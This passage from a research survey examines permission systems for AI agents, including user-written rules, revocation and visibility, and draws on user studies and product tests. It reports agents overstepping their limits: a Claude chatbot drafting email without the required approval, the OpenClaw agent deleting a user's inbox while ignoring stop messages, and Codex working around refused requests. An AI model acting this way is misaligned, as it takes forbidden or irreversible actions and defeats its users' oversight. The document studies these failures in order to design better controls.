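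A third source of authority is the user's past behavior. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people recruited online which personal data an agent could share with which tools. For each item, participants could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or never share. The researchers then built a program to predict these choices. It combined a language model, which received the person's earlier answers and details such as age and attitudes to privacy, with a statistical method that used the choices of people who had answered similarly. The program outputs a decision to allow or deny access to each piece of data, and other software would have to enforce that decision.

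The predictor was correct 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time in the roughly one-quarter of cases where it was most confident. People had allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data, so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of the person's earlier answers, the predictor did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. Answers about one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Even with the full history, it wrongly allowed about 15% of the sharing that people had refused.

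The test was also easier than real use in that Wu and colleagues included only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out every case where the person wanted to decide again next time. Those cases are probably the hardest to predict and the ones where a wrong prediction matters most.

Users' past answers are also an imperfect record of what they want. When participants wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A program that learns from such answers will repeat the mistake. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may be approving out of fatigue. In the invoice example, the user's history might make Shah the likelier recipient, and the program would then choose Shah with high confidence even when the user meant Nair.

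### Rules that users write in advance

A user can set a standing rule in advance that allows a kind of action, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask first. With such a rule, no model has to guess the user's preference. Whether the rule protects the user depends largely on how well its categories of action meet two of Yee's principles, expressiveness and appropriate boundaries.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including e-mail, a trip to the airport and the tasks after it. The user's stated goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

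Participants used one of three designs. Some approved or denied every action. Others had an automatic reviewer, which could allow an action or refer it to the user. The rest set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically in this design.

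| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automatic reviewer | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking users to approve every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The reviewer had referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, so people made the final decision in those cases too. The result therefore does not apply to reviewers that block actions themselves, like the one in Anthropic's tester experiment.

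The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent prompted them. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People who wrote rules felt no less in control than the others. They saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but once Yan counted the time spent writing rules, the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

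It is unclear why these participants approved so much more. The people most opposed to a kind of action may have chosen "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because about 60% of all overreach ran under the rules, even with the actions blocked by "never" rules counted in the total, compared with 40% when people had to approve each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

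Recruitment is another possible weakness. Yan first assigned participants to the designs at random, but later recruited more people only for the rules. Among the 94 participants who were randomly assigned, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action, so the later recruits did not produce the result. However, only 16 people in that smaller sample had written rules, and the interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

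The findings are also limited because no real money or data was at stake. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. For 31 people, their rules led to a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 approved the call. An informed approval of that kind is a legitimate grant under Yee's principle of explicit authorization. The 15 approvals of reading bank transactions would be harder to defend, although some of those people may also have meant them.

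The four categories do fairly well on expressiveness, since they describe consequences that anyone can understand, but poorly on boundaries. "Sending or publishing information" covers both a message the task requires and a public post that the user is away from home. "Allow" permits both and "never" blocks both, so "ask" is the sensible choice. In the study, "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach, but also 11 actions that the task required. Coarse categories do not fully explain the choice of "ask", however. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything the task required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, since they could not know in advance what it would contain.

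Real systems also have to match each tool to a category. Yan built a language-model classifier for this, separately from the user study, and used it to simulate "never" rules. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. The classifier reads a tool's description but not each call's details, so it can recognize that a tool sends e-mail but cannot tell one Priya from the other.

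Narrower rules would separate the cases better, but someone has to write them. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals for the same recipient and propose a rule for the user to confirm. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing such designs and tests six of them in three scenarios, using programs that simulate three kinds of user. No design was best in every case. One of the designs turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan cites the simulations as evidence that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

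For example, suppose the user approves sending the March invoice to Shah and accepts a proposed rule that lets the agent send Shah invoices from then on. The rule works for April's invoice, but it also lets the agent send Shah the invoice for Nair's company, which would reveal what another client pays. To prevent that, the rule would have to specify which invoices belong to which client, a distinction the user makes easily when picking a file and a recipient.

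## Seeing and withdrawing what an agent may do

A rule that lets an agent send invoices to Priya Shah stays in force even if the user forgets writing it. Yee's principles of visibility, revocability and expected ability apply after the user grants a permission. Following them keeps the user's beliefs about who can do what (the actor-ability state) accurate as the user forgets earlier grants and the agent's access changes.

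### Finding out who has access

Yee's example of missing visibility is Back Orifice, a program released in 1998 that let someone else control a Windows computer over the network. It opened no window and did not appear in the list of running tasks. A settings page for each program the user knew about would not have helped, because the user did not know this one existed.

Yee also sketched an interface that lists access by object. In this mock-up, a user inspects the computer's speaker and sees every program that can use it, including any unfamiliar ones. This works only if the list comes from the software that controls access, since a hostile program would not report itself.

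The same view of a mailbox might list a mail agent that can read and draft, a travel-booking agent that can read confirmations, and a weekly report from March that can still send mail. Anthropic's connector settings for Claude instead list the services, such as Gmail, that a user has connected to the chatbot. The user can review Claude's access to each service and disconnect it. Someone who uses agents from several companies would have to check several such lists to find out which agents can send mail from one account.

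Agents can also act out of the user's sight without being malicious. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files and apps, scheduled tasks run even when the user's computer is off. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users to check the results of each run and pause tasks they no longer need. An agent may also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a job. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues could not tell what the subagents were doing or what instructions they were following.

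### What users can change later

Michael and Roesner examined how much control users have after they grant a permission, in both research proposals and products. Between April and early June 2026, they collected 30 works by following citations from influential papers. They kept the 21 that describe a concrete way for individual users to set permissions for an agent that uses tools. Eight were peer-reviewed, 12 were preprints and one was open-source software without a paper. For each, they recorded how users state a policy, how the system turns it into rules, and how it enforces them.

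Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, so a user who notices a mistake during a long session cannot correct it until the session ends. Another two update their rules from the user's answers to prompts, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

The proposals focus more on how permissions are set and enforced. Twelve make policies easier to state, 11 use a formal language for policies, and 12 enforce policies by predictable means, though none does all three. The count of six is based on what each work describes. A prototype's developers could often easily add a way to delete a permission, so the count is better evidence of what researchers have neglected than of technical difficulty.

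Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Using new accounts, they granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, and gave each agent tasks under every available setting. They then withdrew the permissions, repeated the tasks to see whether the agent now failed, and checked whether the menus showed the change.

| Agent | How it handled approval | Control that was missing |
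|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Usually asked, but sometimes approved its own actions | Turning off this automatic approval while keeping the tool |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders and for permission to delete | Withdrawing folder access within the app |
| ChatGPT chat | Asked every time | Approving actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser | Allowing or denying the browser's actions |
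| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automatic reviewer | Using the reviewer for some tools but not others |

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an e-mail draft without asking although "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm by itself, but anyone who reads "Needs approval" will expect to be asked.

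In Cowork, a new session started without the folder permissions of earlier ones, but the earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and still had their permissions when the user reopened them. Michael and Roesner found no way to end this access permanently except through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in its remote browser, although the ordinary chat needed permission to do so.

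These tests were small, and the companies do not publish how their permission systems work. But a few sessions are enough to show that a menu lacks a control or that a setting does not always work as labeled. Most of the products let users change permissions over time, unlike most of the research proposals.

Anthropic has since changed both products. For individual subscribers on its paid plans, new Cowork tasks started on the desktop have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October. Tasks that began on the user's computer before then continue to run there. The new tasks can reach the computer only while the desktop app is open. They can normally open local files only in folders the user has connected, but when Claude controls the screen, it can also reach files elsewhere through applications the user has approved. Anthropic's safety guide tells users to choose folders carefully but does not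 explain how to disconnect one. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, closing the desktop app cuts cloud sessions off from the computer, though they continue to run. This is useful in an emergency, but it does not revoke access, because the folders are still connected when the app reopens.

For the chatbot, Anthropic's connector guide now refers users to instructions for making Claude ask before each use of a particular tool. This may be the control that Michael and Roesner could not find. The label "Needs approval" can still mislead. Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a short note for developers, that it counts as allowed in auto mode, where an automatic reviewer replaces the user's approval.

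### Why access can survive revocation

A working revoke button may still leave the agent with access the user meant to remove. One cause is overlapping permissions, a problem Sharma and Grossman describe in AC4A, their permission system for agents. Suppose a user lets an agent read the calendar for October 2026 and later lets it read all of 2026. AC4A keeps both permissions, so if the user removes only one, the agent can still read October under the other.

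In set notation, let G₁ to Gₖ be the abilities that each of an agent's grants provides. Its real abilities are all of these combined:

- R = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₖ
- Removing G₁ takes away only G₁ \ (G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₖ), the abilities that no other grant provides.

By Yee's definition, a failed revocation can leave the user worse off than no revocation. Before removing the October permission, the user knew that the agent could read October, so R ⊆ P held. Afterwards the user believes that it cannot, so P has shrunk but R has not, and R ⊆ P no longer holds.

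AC4A warns users that a permission is redundant if they add the month after the year, but if they add the year after the month, it leaves them to manage the overlap. It could also warn them when they remove a permission, by applying to that permission the subtraction it already uses for tool calls. The warning could show that the agent can still read October and which grant allows it.

Old sessions cause a similar problem, as the Cowork tests showed. The user thinks of Cowork as one actor, but the software stores permissions separately for each session. Under Yee's principle of appropriate boundaries, withdrawing Cowork's access to a folder should withdraw it in every session, including old ones.

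Authority that an agent has passed on is harder to withdraw. An agent often delegates by giving another agent a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. Services can check some of these tokens offline, without contacting the issuer. This is convenient across company boundaries, but a service may not learn that the user has revoked a token. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) calls this the propagation problem. For revocation to take effect immediately, services would have to check online again, which would remove the main advantage of such tokens.

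Tokens that expire quickly limit the delay. If a token lasts ten minutes, a service that is never notified of the revocation will accept it for at most ten more minutes. That may be acceptable for reading a calendar, but an agent can send a lot of mail in ten minutes. Bhatia and Neuman's argument explains why revocation may fail along a chain of agents, but they present no experiment to measure how often it does.

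### Revoking does not undo

Yee warned that revoking authority means "desist", not "undo". If a user disconnects an agent from a mailbox, the messages it has sent remain sent, and their recipients may already have acted on them. A file the agent deleted can be recovered only if some system kept a copy. Revoking access also does not take back information the agent has already read. When a Cowork session in the cloud opens a local file, Anthropic's servers process the contents, and disconnecting the folder later does not change that.

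Revocability therefore gives the least protection where a mistake is most serious. Designers can make some actions easier to reverse, for example by moving deleted files to a trash folder or delaying outgoing mail for a few minutes. For actions that still cannot be reversed, the user has to decide before the agent acts. Cowork, for instance, asks before permanently deleting files. This safeguard does not apply when Claude controls the user's screen, since it can then delete files through other applications.

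Salerno and colleagues found that developers already think about permissions this way. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes, and preferred to do any justified deletion personally. The researchers suggest that a permission prompt should state whether the user can reverse the action and how.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, a user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment. The assistant pays a holding deposit and then contacts the letting agency's agent to submit the documents. The agency's agent requires the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds what the user permitted and stops the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit because the application was not completed.

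Bhatia and Neuman propose that a credential for a costly action should also carry the authority and instructions for limiting the damage if a later step fails, such as by canceling a pending charge. Any agent holding the credential could then limit the damage, even if it never saw the original plan. If a deposit cannot be recovered, they want the system to show the user the choice between losing the money and sharing data before it stops. They do not know how the system should proceed if the user is asleep.

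Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize that the proposal could lead developers to put less effort into preventing mistakes if undoing them becomes easy. Nobody has yet measured this effect in such systems.

### When an instruction looks like a limit

Under the principle of expected ability, an interface must not lead users to think they have powers they lack. A chat with an agent can give users this false impression, as a widely reported incident in February 2026 shows. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini and had access to e-mail. According to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue told the agent to suggest which messages it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

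This had worked well on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text a model can process. The instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting mail.

Yue tried to use a phone to stop the agent. In the screenshot of the conversation, Yue asks at 6:00 p.m. what is happening and sends three increasingly urgent orders to stop over the next three minutes, while the agent keeps issuing commands. Yue finally ran to the Mac mini to stop it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, though one command in the screenshot covered only messages from before 15 February that were not on a list to keep.

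Yue appeared to be able to withhold approval for deletions and to stop the agent by sending it a message, but the system did not reliably provide either power. In Yee's terms, P₀ contained two abilities that were missing from R₀. Weeks of successful testing made the first more believable, but they only showed how the model behaved while the instruction was still in its context. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", though the interface made the mistake easy, because an agent that accepts "ask me first" and complies for weeks gives its user little reason to suspect that nothing enforces the request.

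A permission that excluded deletion would have held regardless of what the model remembered. Users can set this kind of limit in Claude's connectors by marking the tools that write or delete as "Blocked". According to Hartherz, the connection still has full permissions, so the protection depends on Claude's software rather than on the connected service. When a user types a restriction into a chat, the software around the model could either enforce it or make clear to the user that it is only an instruction. A stop button should likewise act on the program that runs the agent, without waiting for the model to process a message.

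Even an enforced refusal may cover less than the user thinks. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Agents commonly look for another way to do the task after a denial. This helps if the user objected only to a particular command, but if the user objected to the result, the agent may achieve it anyway. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate controls for denying one action and for ruling out a whole approach. In their example, a user may want to stop an agent only from reading a password file, or from attempting anything that requires the password.

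### Limits that people can read

The same study asked practitioners what would help. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107:

- 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs.
- 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources.
- 47.7% wanted more transparency about the agent's activity.
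- 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed.

One interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been, which resembles Yee's speaker mock-up. Another wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. A log of past actions helps the user find damage to repair. A list of active permissions helps the user prevent more damage, and a log cannot replace it because an agent may hold a dangerous permission for months before using it.

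The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented. People who want a log also may not read it. Of the respondents, 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

This supports an objection to visibility, that displaying all of an agent's authority would overwhelm people. A complete list for a coding agent with 40 tools and access to 100 repositories would have 4,000 entries.

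Yee replied that the display should show the limits of what each actor can do, in terms the user understands, but need not include every technical detail. For the coding agent, the single line "Can read and change code in all your repositories" might be enough. A summary can work because, under the condition R ⊆ P, it may overstate the agent's abilities but must not understate them.

A technically accurate permission can fail this test. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that may read only this week's calendar. If an event is marked as weekly, the agent can also infer something about next week, so "can read this week's calendar" understates what it can learn. The broader "can read your calendar" would avoid this problem, but a display that described every permission as "can do anything" would not help the user choose what to revoke.

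AC4A comes close to the display Yee described. Its dashboard groups active permissions by resource, can present them as plain sentences, and lets the user remove any of them. A separate log shows which permissions allowed or blocked each attempted access. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the dashboard in case studies but did not test whether people understand it. Hossain and colleagues tested their prompts with people, but each prompt concerned a single action rather than everything an agent could still do.

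Neither result shows that users can correctly tell from a summary of an agent's authority what the agent can and cannot do. Asking users whether they understand would not show this either. In the practitioner survey, 73% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% said they had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.
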